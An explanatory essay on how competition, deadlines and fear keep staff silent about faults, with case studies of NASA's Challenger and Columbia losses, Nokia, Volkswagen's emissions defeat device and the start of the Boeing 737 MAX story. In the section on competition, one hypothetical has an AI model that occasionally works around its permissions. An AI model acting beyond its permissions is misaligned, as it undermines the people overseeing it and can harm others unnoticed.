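The same researchers explain the liars' club as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose two teams are each hiding a fault, and give each outcome an invented score. If both keep quiet, each gets 1. If only one exposes the other, the exposing team gets 3, because the deadline slips and it can fix its own fault unnoticed, while the exposed team gets −3. If each exposes the other, both get −2.

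If the teams never work together again, each does better by exposing the other. But most will work together again, and an exposed team can retaliate. Let d be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose that a single exposure leads to mutual exposure ever afterwards. Keeping quiet then pays if

1/(1 − d) ≥ 3 − 2d/(1 − d)

which holds when d is at least 0.4. Colleagues who meet every week are well above that. Friendly, stable relations between teams, which usually look like a sign of a healthy company, can therefore help to keep faults hidden. The game also offers neither team a reward for admitting its own fault, which is what a manager would most want to change.

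### How silence adds to time pressure

Perlow spent 19 months observing Versity.com, an internet start-up founded by four University of Michigan students to put lecture notes online. Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003) follows the company from its launch through a $125 million valuation to bankruptcy. Perlow saw senior people keep quiet as deadlines approached, in an industry where speaking up seemed to risk slowing business down. The chief executive never fully explained his worries about competitors or about the ethics of the company's main product. The founders did not voice their doubts about his reasons for selling the company.

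They told Perlow, though. In Perlow's account, they badly wanted the company to succeed, and kept quiet because they thought silence would get the work done quickly and protect their relationships.

From this research, Perlow and Nelson Repenning developed a theory of how silence and time pressure reinforce each other. When a disagreement arises in a team that is short of time, settling it would take hours that nobody thinks they can spare, so someone gives way or says nothing. This saves time at first, but the problem remains in the work, and later the task takes longer than planned or fails and has to start again. The team then has even less time, and its members feel even less able to spend it on the next disagreement.

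In *When You Say Yes But Mean No*, Perlow calls the result a "silent spiral". Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) argue in *The speed trap* that a need for fast action, which people usually attribute to the outside world, can also come from an organisation's own past emphasis on speed. Staff at such a company may blame a competitor for pressure they partly created themselves.

Whether dropping disagreements saves time overall depends on how often they conceal real problems. Suppose settling a disagreement takes 2 hours, and a real problem left unresolved loses 20 hours later. If one disagreement in four conceals a real problem, dropping it saves 2 hours now but loses an average of 5 later. If only one in twenty does, the average loss is 1 hour and the team is right to move on. People can easily misjudge this trade-off because the time saved shows up in this week's schedule, while the loss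 comes later and may fall on another team.

Silence can also spread without a deadline. The Systems Thinker's *Breaking the Organizational Code of Silence* summarises interviews by Perlow and Stephanie Williams with executives and employees in a range of organisations. People who held back often became anxious or resentful, came to distrust the colleagues involved and then held back more. A quieter month after a launch would not necessarily break this cycle.

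Versity was a single company, and Perlow did not think silence alone had ruined it, since the dotcom bubble burst at the same time. Research on how fast companies make decisions has produced conflicting results, with some evidence linking fast decisions to better performance in fast-changing markets. A team can decide quickly and still hear objections if it limits them to a fixed hour.

### When competition could help

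In the chip simulation, hiding faults made the product later and worse, which makes losing to a competitor more likely. The company would have gained from an early report, but the person who made it risked being blamed for the delay. If leaders reward people who report faults early, the wish to win could encourage candour.

Competition probably encourages candour most about faults that would lose the contest. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives worse answers than the rival's. Customers will notice within days, so managers who want to win will want to know before the launch. If the engineer instead finds that the model occasionally works around its permissions, customers may not notice for months, and any harm may fall on other people. Reporting this problem delays the launch without improving the product's chances. Competition could therefore make staff more open about poor performance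 and less open about hazards. A company that only counted how often staff spoke up might see this as an improvement.

In strategy+business' *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, Gavin Kilduff suggests that people in organisations with fierce rivals may also be more committed and loyal to one another, though he was still investigating this. Rivalry does seem to make people try harder, since runners were about 5 seconds per kilometre faster in races against a rival. A loyal engineer might put that extra effort into finding faults, or might keep quiet to avoid letting the team down, and the running times don't show which is more likely.

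High standards and candour can coexist. Edmondson's 2018 book treats standards and psychological safety as separate dimensions, and associates high standards with anxiety when psychological safety is low and with learning when it is high. Managers' behaviour may strongly influence whether people speak up. In DiMuccio and Sattari's survey, 67% of men with more open managers said they would probably interrupt a sexist comment directly, compared with 41% of men with less open ones.

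### Direct tests and inferences

Of the studies here, the survey of men in combative workplaces most directly tests whether competition is statistically linked to silence, and it concerned rivalry among colleagues. Fieldworkers have also watched people hide problems under deadlines. The case against rivalry between companies is less direct, because it combines research on how people treat opponents with separate research on how they speak to their own managers.

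| Proposed link | Evidence | Direct or inferred | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combative culture and silence | Surveys by DiMuccio and Sattari | Direct, but correlational | Whether people treat safety hazards like sexist remarks |
| Deadlines and silence | Fieldwork by Ford and Sterman and by Perlow and colleagues | Direct observation | Whether the same people would have spoken with more time |
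| Contest culture and silence | Lower psychological safety, reported by Berdahl and colleagues | Inferred | Whether the culture itself causes the fear |
| Rivalry between organisations and silence | Deception of opponents, measured by Kilduff and colleagues | Inferred | Whether people also hide faults from their own side |
| Narrow goals and silence | Neglect and misconduct, reviewed by Ordóñez and colleagues | Inferred | Whether people miss hazards or hide them |
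| Forced ranking and silence | Research on punitive appraisals | Inferred | Whether ranking has the same effect under a fair manager |

Researchers could test the link between organisational rivalry and silence fairly cheaply by staging a hazard, as Noort and colleagues did with the plank, and telling half the participants that a team from a rival university was about to finish first.

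## NASA and the losses of Challenger and Columbia

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Before each one, engineers had told their managers they were worried about the fault that caused it. Two official investigations traced these warnings from the engineers to the managers who could have acted on them.

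### The night before Challenger's launch

Two solid-fuel boosters, built by the contractor Morton Thiokol, helped lift the shuttle. A pair of rubber O-rings at each joint between the booster's segments kept the hot gas in. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that failing to work on the joint immediately risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

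Boisjoly's worry about cold came mainly from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C), the lowest so far. Afterwards he found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed too slowly, the second might not seal at all. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

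According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers first raised concerns about the cold at 5:45 p.m. on the evening before the launch, in a call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they were recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme one level above them. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to escalate the matter.

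In a second call, starting at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning, and some evidence supported him. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and O-rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F (−1°C), though not in a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

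Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's staff talked among themselves for about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend a launch. They reasoned that the first ring could erode three times as much as it ever had and still seal, and that the second would hold if the first failed.

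At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's director heard the next morning that the issue had been settled. Neither Aldrich nor his superior at headquarters nor the launch director heard about Thiokol's objections. The launch director later said they would not have launched if they had known. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

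### Where the engineers stopped

Thompson had walked up the table during the caucus and sketched the joint for the managers again. "When he realized he wasn't getting through, he just stopped," Boisjoly testified. Boisjoly then tried again with photographs of the soot, and stopped when he saw that he "couldn't get anybody to listen". By his account nobody else in the room spoke up, and no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Robert Ebeling, who had called the first meeting about the cold that afternoon, did not confront the managers that night. Ten years later he said on television that he felt he should have done more.

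In this testimony Boisjoly did not mention any fear of punishment. In terms of the decision rule given earlier, perceived impact had fallen almost to zero. He also thought managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide, so he saw no point in going further. That belief may explain why he did not answer Reinartz's open question, which was the last chance to tell NASA that Thiokol's engineers still disagreed with their managers.

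Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was not in the caucus and argued with Mulloy and Reinartz during it. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the tested range. After the call he argued again for a delay and was told it was not his concern. But Mulloy and Hardy remembered McDonald making only one comment on the open line, about the second ring being in position to seal, and Hardy took it as support for launching.

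Hardy testified that everyone had been free to speak and that the discussion was much like those before earlier flights. Even if he was right, the engineers could still have gone unheard. The people on this call argued for more than two hours, unlike the start-up founders Perlow watched, who avoided disagreements to save time.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Before earlier flights, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund later told the Commission. He did not notice the change until days afterward. Boisjoly noticed it at the time, and described a meeting in which the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

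Reversing the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate of the chance of losing the shuttle is one in ten. The launch would be cancelled if its sponsor had to show that the chance was below one in a thousand, but it would go ahead on the same evidence if the doubter had to show that disaster was more likely than not. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings recover their shape.

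Challenger was lost because one joint failed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because those in the other five joints held.

NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and Mulloy thought Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Witnesses quoted him as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said that he might have used some of those words, but that he was asking whether the data supported a limit of 53°F. In effect, he was asking those who wanted to change the rules to justify the change. That is sensible when past experience covers the new conditions, but no shuttle had flown with O-rings as cold as Challenger's were expected to be.

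### The flight rate and the customer

NASA had promised routine, economical access to space, and it had to fly often to keep the cost of each flight low. According to the Commission, one early plan called for a launch every week. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. It scheduled 15 for 1986, although its two simulators could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 a year. Many contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles.

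That pace also left less time to notice faults. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, four days before inspectors finished examining the boosters from the previous flight and found O-ring erosion.

The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch, and it rejected a rumour that the crew were to speak live during the president's State of the Union address. It described pressure from launch dates, paying customers and a "can-do" attitude that made staff reluctant to refuse a request. These are some of the parts of a culture of winning, although the Commission did not name a rival that NASA was trying to beat.

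The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Keeping NASA's business is a plausible motive, but the managers did not admit to it. Mason said that the remarks by Hardy and Mulloy made little difference to his thinking. Lund said that he had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail. Even Boisjoly, when asked where the pressure on his managers came from, cited comments on the call and did not mention the contract.

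### Foam and the countdown to 2004

Seventeen years later, the hazard was insulating foam breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the tank shed foam on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. A ramp near the front of the tank lost foam on about 10% of flights. The shuttle came home each time, and engineers and managers gradually began to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

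In October 2002 a large piece from that ramp hit a booster. A photographic analysis group recommended classing the loss as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it, or show that it was harmless, before flying again. Managers had classed every earlier ramp loss they knew of as an anomaly. This time they asked only for an explanation, due after the next launch, and then moved the due date until after Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, who would chair the team managing Columbia's mission, attended the review that accepted this and did not question it. During the mission she wrote of the argument for flying: "Rationale was lousy then and still is."

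NASA was then working towards 19 February 2004, the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. Meeting the date would take ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Staff found the screensaver funny because they thought the date impossible, but they could also see from it what headquarters cared about.

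Several senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure. Many of their staff disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the staff. Part of that evidence came from the monthly briefings for NASA's head. More than half of the slides typically dealt with the number of spare days left in the schedule for launching Node 2, which had fallen to zero by December 2002.

### Three requests for pictures

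Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch, on 16 January 2003. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they asked a manager to get pictures of the wing in orbit. A contractor's manager made a second request on 21 January. Later that day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a third: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

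Two managers had meanwhile contacted the military, which could photograph the shuttle. When Ham heard about this on 22 January, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers on Rocha's team, and later said she had not known they wanted pictures. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes obtained by the Board, Ham said that even if they saw damage they could do nothing about it, but the Board later described a rescue that might have brought the crew home.

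Engineers heard that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". The engineers wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but first had to show that it was bad enough to justify taking them. The burden of proof was again reversed, though nobody seems to have intended this. Some engineers also took the refusal as a final answer to their own request, when it was partly a response to someone else's.

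Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and citing NASA's safety posters, which said, "If it's not safe, say so." He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it because, he told the Board, he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day, a colleague in mission operations offered to seek the pictures through another channel. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. His team also considered including the request in its presentation to managers but dropped the idea.

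Managers' failure to listen is only part of the story, because the engineers were also unsure how dangerous the damage was. Rocha's team estimated the damage with a program that had been tested only on debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. The program predicted a hole deeper than the protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. They concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, while stressing how uncertain it was. On 26 January, after talking to two Boeing analysts about the remaining case, Rocha told his managers that it showed no danger either, but he and his colleagues still wanted the pictures.

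The team's uncertainty became less clear as its findings were passed up to senior managers. So many engineers came to its briefing on 24 January that some stood in the hallway. An hour later a manager summarised the briefing for Ham's group without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham asked whether the damage meant anything more than repairs after landing. The official minutes left out the foam. An engineer at NASA's Langley centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, in case heat had got into the wheel well. He sent his favourable results widely but the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers.

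### Pressure or habit

The Commission attributed the loss of Challenger mainly to flawed decision-making and communication in an agency straining to meet its flight schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the launch to what she named normalisation of deviance, in which NASA had accepted O-ring damage in small steps while following its own procedures. In her account, managers did not knowingly break safety rules to keep to the schedule, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* lists production pressure, demands for efficiency, respect for hierarchy and rule-following as part of the culture she described.

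Much of the Commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's account. After O-ring damage in 1985, NASA required a formal waiver before each launch, and Mulloy signed six in a row. According to the Commission, his superiors did not know about the waivers, although Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem. When asked why he had not told Aldrich about the argument with Thiokol, he said that no launch rule had been broken and that managers at his level had resolved the issue. Aldrich said that the rules clearly required managers to report critical problems, but he supposed that Marshall's managers had not thought this one critical, in which case they broke the rule without believing they had.

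Feynman, whom the Board quoted, recognized that past successful flights did not prove the shuttle was safe. He put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1% per flight. At that rate, there is about a 79% chance that 24 consecutive flights would all succeed, so the record that Challenger's managers relied on was consistent with a serious risk.

Pressure from NASA as the customer, or at least its demand for proof, explains the decision on the night before the launch better than years of normalisation do. Thiokol's engineers had accepted some erosion, but they opposed launching in that cold, and so did Lund at first. He changed his mind within hours of hearing NASA's objections.

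Columbia's loss also had both causes, habit and schedule pressure, but the habit came first. Managers were calling foam damage a repair issue by 1990, more than a decade before NASA set the Node 2 date, so that deadline cannot have started the habit, though it may have strengthened it. In October 2002, managers declined for the first time to classify a known loss of foam from the ramp as an anomaly, when doing so threatened the schedule. The Board thought the deadline seemed to have influenced that decision, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the accident.

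In December 1988, soon after NASA resumed flying following the loss of Challenger, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, and mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the second day. In 2003, managers facing a similar strike on Columbia turned down a request to photograph the shuttle. The contrast suggests that caution after a disaster can wear off. The Board observed that an organisation's culture can survive reorganisations and changes of key staff.

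Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's use of her idea does not independently confirm it. Also, because both investigations started from a disaster, they could not show how often managers had overruled similar doubts without harm, or how often a warning had stopped a dangerous launch.

### Independent authority and formal dissent

After Challenger, NASA lowered its planned flight rate. *Implementation of the Recommendations* projected at most 14 flights a year, to be reached by 1994. But schedule pressure later returned. The Board calculated that the four flights planned for the five months before the Node 2 deadline would have required an effort comparable to the one just before Challenger.

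The reforms after Columbia gave more attention to who had the authority to refuse a waiver. The Board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any waivers. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose staff can challenge a project without depending on its manager. Under this system, a manager responsible for the schedule should no longer be able to waive a safety requirement alone, as Mulloy did.

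NASA also adopted a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it anyway or ask for a review at the next level up. In a formal dissent, the two sides set out the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and the dispute can go as far as NASA's administrator. The process would have given Rocha a procedure for going above his managers, which he had seen as a breach of the chain of command. It would have done less to change his belief that nobody would listen without definitive data.

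In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before further work on the tank's foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and approved the launch. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely. Their objections had reached the administrator and received a reasoned answer, which had not happened in 1986 or 2003. But they were two of the most senior people in the agency, so the case is weak evidence about whether an engineer several levels down would get the same hearing.

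## Nokia and Volkswagen: targets that staff thought could not be met

Many middle managers at Nokia, the Finnish company that sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, doubted that they could meet their deadlines but told senior managers that they would. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had told their managers plainly that they opposed the launch. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) examined the years from 2005 to 2010, when Nokia failed to produce a phone to match Apple's iPhone. They interviewed senior and middle managers, engineers and outside experts, holding 76 interviews between November 2012 and February 2014. Nokia's staff mostly hid delays and poor quality rather than danger, but an engineer might hide a hazard in the same way, from the people who could act on it.

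### Two kinds of fear at Nokia

Nokia's senior managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and saw Apple as a threat. The chief executive brought up touch screens at every executive meeting. One senior manager said that learning which operating system the iPhone would use "made my hair stand on end". The managers also feared investors, who expected strong sales every quarter. They responded by pressing their staff to work faster, and one of them later called the pressure on the software teams "insane".

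Most of Nokia's middle managers had little fear of competitors. Many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, and senior managers played down the threat in public to protect sales and morale. The middle managers feared their superiors instead. They described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people in front of colleagues. Another executive reportedly pounded a table so hard that fruit went flying. Staff sometimes had to reapply for their jobs after a reorganisation, and Finland had few other employers of Nokia's standing.

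Most of Nokia's staff therefore felt their leaders' fear of Apple only as pressure from above. Vuori and Huy tentatively suggest that middle managers who feared competitors directly might have resisted that pressure and been more honest about what they could deliver. If so, a company might get more candour by telling staff how strong its rivals are than by setting deadlines without explanation. The researchers left that idea for others to test.

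### Reports of progress that did not exist

One middle manager recalled a supervisor asking for the points on a chart to be moved to give executives a better impression. Other staff hid poor usability test results or built demonstrations to fake progress. One unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected another unit to be late first, which would give it six more weeks. The team leaders in the "liars' club" at the defence contractor had kept quiet about delays for the same reason.

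A false progress report is a form of silence, because the person giving it knowingly withholds a concern. It can do more harm than saying nothing, because a manager who hears nothing may start asking questions that a reassuring chart would make seem unnecessary.

According to one senior manager, Nokia's phones came out one or two years late, but people always talked as if they were one or two months from completion. So nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. Suppose a phone needs another 18 months of work, and a six-month repair to its software would save nine of them. The repair is worthwhile, but an executive who believes only two months of work remain will see it as a long delay, and may make the same mistake every month for a year.

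Executives also favoured people who gave them good news. When asked why he had not explained that the deadlines were impossible, one software manager replied that someone else always said yes. His responsibilities were then cut. Even if most managers gave honest estimates, a company that awarded work to whoever promised the earliest date would tend to choose the most exaggerated promise.

A few long-serving managers had earned enough money and respect to speak bluntly with little fear. One of them, a software leader, was known for confronting senior managers directly, but he could not get the executives to listen, and a colleague described him as "completely sidelined".

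The damage was greatest in Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's main smartphones. Its design was old, and its developers needed time to modernise it. But Nokia was running 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and the teams behind them kept asking for changes to suit their own products, so the developers added one patch after another. A senior manager knew that Nokia had to replace Symbian but would not say so publicly, for fear of hurting sales.

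Meanwhile, Nokia's leaders kept promising more. Its first touch-screen phone came out in 2008, about a year and a half late. An executive then said the N97, Nokia's next challenger to the iPhone, would change how people thought about mobile devices. It went on sale in 2009, and a senior manager later called its quality a "total fiasco". Another said the problems came as a surprise. Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010, and in February 2011 it turned to Microsoft for software.

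Nokia's executives were easy to mislead because none of them was a software expert. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Apple's Steve Jobs, who also feared rivals and frightened subordinates, but knew the iPhone well enough to notice a false claim. The comparison relies on published accounts of Apple rather than interviews there, but it suggests that frightened staff can much more easily mislead leaders who cannot check the work themselves.

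### What the interviews can establish

Everyone the researchers interviewed already knew the outcome, and people who have watched a project fail may remember doubts they did not have at the time. Fear is also a more sympathetic explanation for a false report than ambition, and an executive may prefer to say that staff lied rather than admit to not having asked.

Vuori and Huy tried to limit these problems by asking about specific events and comparing the accounts of people at different levels. They also found evidence from the period, including a 2007 news article about fear driving Nokia's staff to join unions and the private notes of two employees. They showed their explanation to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They then sent a summary to 331 managers. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 agreed.

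The documents are stronger evidence than the later agreement, because the people who wrote them did not know that Nokia would fail. They show that people were afraid, but not how much the fear delayed Symbian. Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline. Competition had also shifted from radio technology to software, where Apple and Google were already strong.

Nokia's board later changed how it dealt with senior managers. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), a summary of further research by the same pair, describes new rules for conversation between the two groups and a practice of generating many options instead of defending one. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) links such changes to Nokia's move from phones to networks. Better conversations between directors and executives would not necessarily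 make middle managers more candid.

### Volkswagen's engineers object

Volkswagen also had an ambitious target under Martin Winterkorn, who became chief executive in 2007. It aimed to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker by 2018, and expected diesel cars to help it grow in the United States. In the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen accepted that selling diesels there had been "an important strategic goal". But in 2006 its engineers were already working on the software used to cheat emissions tests, so the 2018 target cannot explain how the cheating began.

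The United States was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants in exhaust gas, for 2007 model-year cars. Supervisors in Volkswagen's engine development realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the limits and still attracted enough buyers. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, the difficulty was giving customers the performance they wanted.

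Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, faced a similar conflict with a larger engine. Its cars cleaned their exhaust with a solution of urea and water. Using enough of it on the road would have required a larger tank, which meant a smaller boot, and drivers would have had to visit a garage more often.

Engineers at both companies avoided the conflict by using software that recognised the standard American emissions test. Such software is known in US law as a defeat device. The car's emission controls worked well enough to pass the test, but the software made them much less effective on the road, where cars with Volkswagen's smaller engine sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

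Some engineers objected before these cars went on sale. On 17 May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that a function borrowed from Audi served only to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" in its existing form. That autumn, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting around November, staff explained what the software was for and how it worked. The head of engine development decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

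These engineers had the courage and the evidence to speak up, and they escalated the matter. Their objection failed because the person with the power to act understood it and chose to continue. Under the earlier decision rule, that answer would have sharply lowered the perceived impact of objecting again within the department, even without any threat of punishment.

Staff objected again, but they also helped keep the software working. In 2012 parts were failing in some cars, and engineers suspected the software was leaving those cars in test mode on the road. They explained this separately to two senior supervisors, and each told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then improved the software so that it also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because the wheel stays still in a laboratory test.

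Some employees raised concerns about this expansion and asked their superiors to decide. The company-wide head of engine development approved it around April 2013. The employees may have been making a last attempt to stop the change, or trying to make someone else responsible for it. The statement of facts does not specify which, or whether those who objected in 2006 were among those who did the later work.

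### How the deception came out

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by testing three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year.

On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors' direct instructions and told California's regulators that some cars controlled their emissions differently in tests. On 3 September the company formally admitted using a defeat device. When the employee spoke, regulators already had the road test results and were threatening not to approve the next year's cars, so a disclosure was much more likely to have an effect than an internal objection had been in 2006.

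As the admission approached, about 40 other employees of Volkswagen and Audi destroyed evidence by deleting thousands of documents. They did so after a company lawyer made remarks that several people understood as advice to delete them. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It had already committed about $11 billion to compensating customers and reducing pollution. Six executives and employees faced charges, and the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017.

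### How far up the knowledge went

Volkswagen's admissions do not establish what its most senior leaders knew. In the statement of facts, "supervisors" generally means senior employees below the company's management board. Winterkorn resigned in September 2015, saying he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part. The company limited its legal admissions to US law.

The BBC reports that the statement draws heavily on an investigation that Volkswagen commissioned from the law firm Jones Day. The admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent crimes by its own staff. But it may well prefer an account that implicates no one on the board, and the statement says that it omits some of the known facts. An engineer, James Liang, separately told the US Department of Justice that he had helped to design the software from about 2006, which supports the account of how the cheating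 began.

Volkswagen's leaders maintained that they had dealt with the problem. Supervisory board chairman Hans Dieter Pötsch said in a statement published by Just Auto that "we are no longer the same company". By then Volkswagen had dismissed six people and reorganised its whistleblower system, though American prosecutors still considered its reforms incomplete.

German courts are still deciding who was responsible. In 2025, after almost four years of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Two received prison sentences of several years and two suspended sentences. The verdicts are under appeal. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that the last of five large fraud trials began there on 24 November 2026, against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things,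 of knowing about the illegal software and failing in their duty to stop production and sales. The defendants are presumed innocent, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

Volkswagen's dispute over money with Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, has also reopened. Volkswagen settled its claims against him in 2021. According to Autohaus' *Dieselskandal*, Stadler was to pay €4.1 million towards damage of about €300 million attributed to him. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Celle has since ruled the process behind the settlement invalid.

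### Fear, ambition or self-interest

Vuori and Huy asked some of Nokia's managers whether they had hidden problems out of self-interest. One said no, because he knew he would suffer more later, as with putting off a visit to the dentist. Another described promising an early date as "sales work" that won resources for a team, and said that saying yes brought much more benefit than being right. Fear and self-interest probably both contributed, sometimes in the same person. Reassuring staff that they can safely report a delay would do little about self-interest if the team with the most optimistic schedule still got the resources.

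At Volkswagen, ambition is the best-documented motive for the original decision. Supervisors wanted to sell diesels in America and would not accept an engine that too few people would buy. By 2015 employees were also acting out of self-interest, deleting files to protect both the company and themselves. Fear may explain why people who had objected went along with the software in the years between, but the statement of facts records no threats against them and little about their reasons.

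Ambition seems to be a better explanation for why leaders at both companies kept their targets than for why staff complied. The targets had side effects of neglect at Nokia and dishonesty at both companies, as research on narrow goals would predict.

The two companies needed different remedies. Nokia's executives lacked information that their middle managers had, so a safe way to report delays could have helped them get it. Volkswagen's head of engine development already knew about the problem, so the engineers would have had to report it to the board or a regulator, and the board might not have acted.

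Independent testing could have helped at either company without requiring a frightened employee to speak up. One of Nokia's software managers said a competent person could see how much work remained just by trying the phone. At Volkswagen, outsiders needed only three cars and equipment to measure their exhaust on the road.

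## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's own employees were responsible for many of the official checks on the 737 MAX, and staff had recorded doubts about MCAS from 2012 onwards. Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

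### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering a completely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, announced that it would buy 260 Airbus jets. It would also buy 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with new engines, though Boeing's board did not approve that version until the next month. One analyst estimated that updating the 737, first certified in 1967, would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

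Airlines also wanted their pilots to switch from older 737s with little extra training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". An engineer who proposed a feature that pilots would have to practise in a simulator was therefore challenging the terms on which Boeing was selling the plane.

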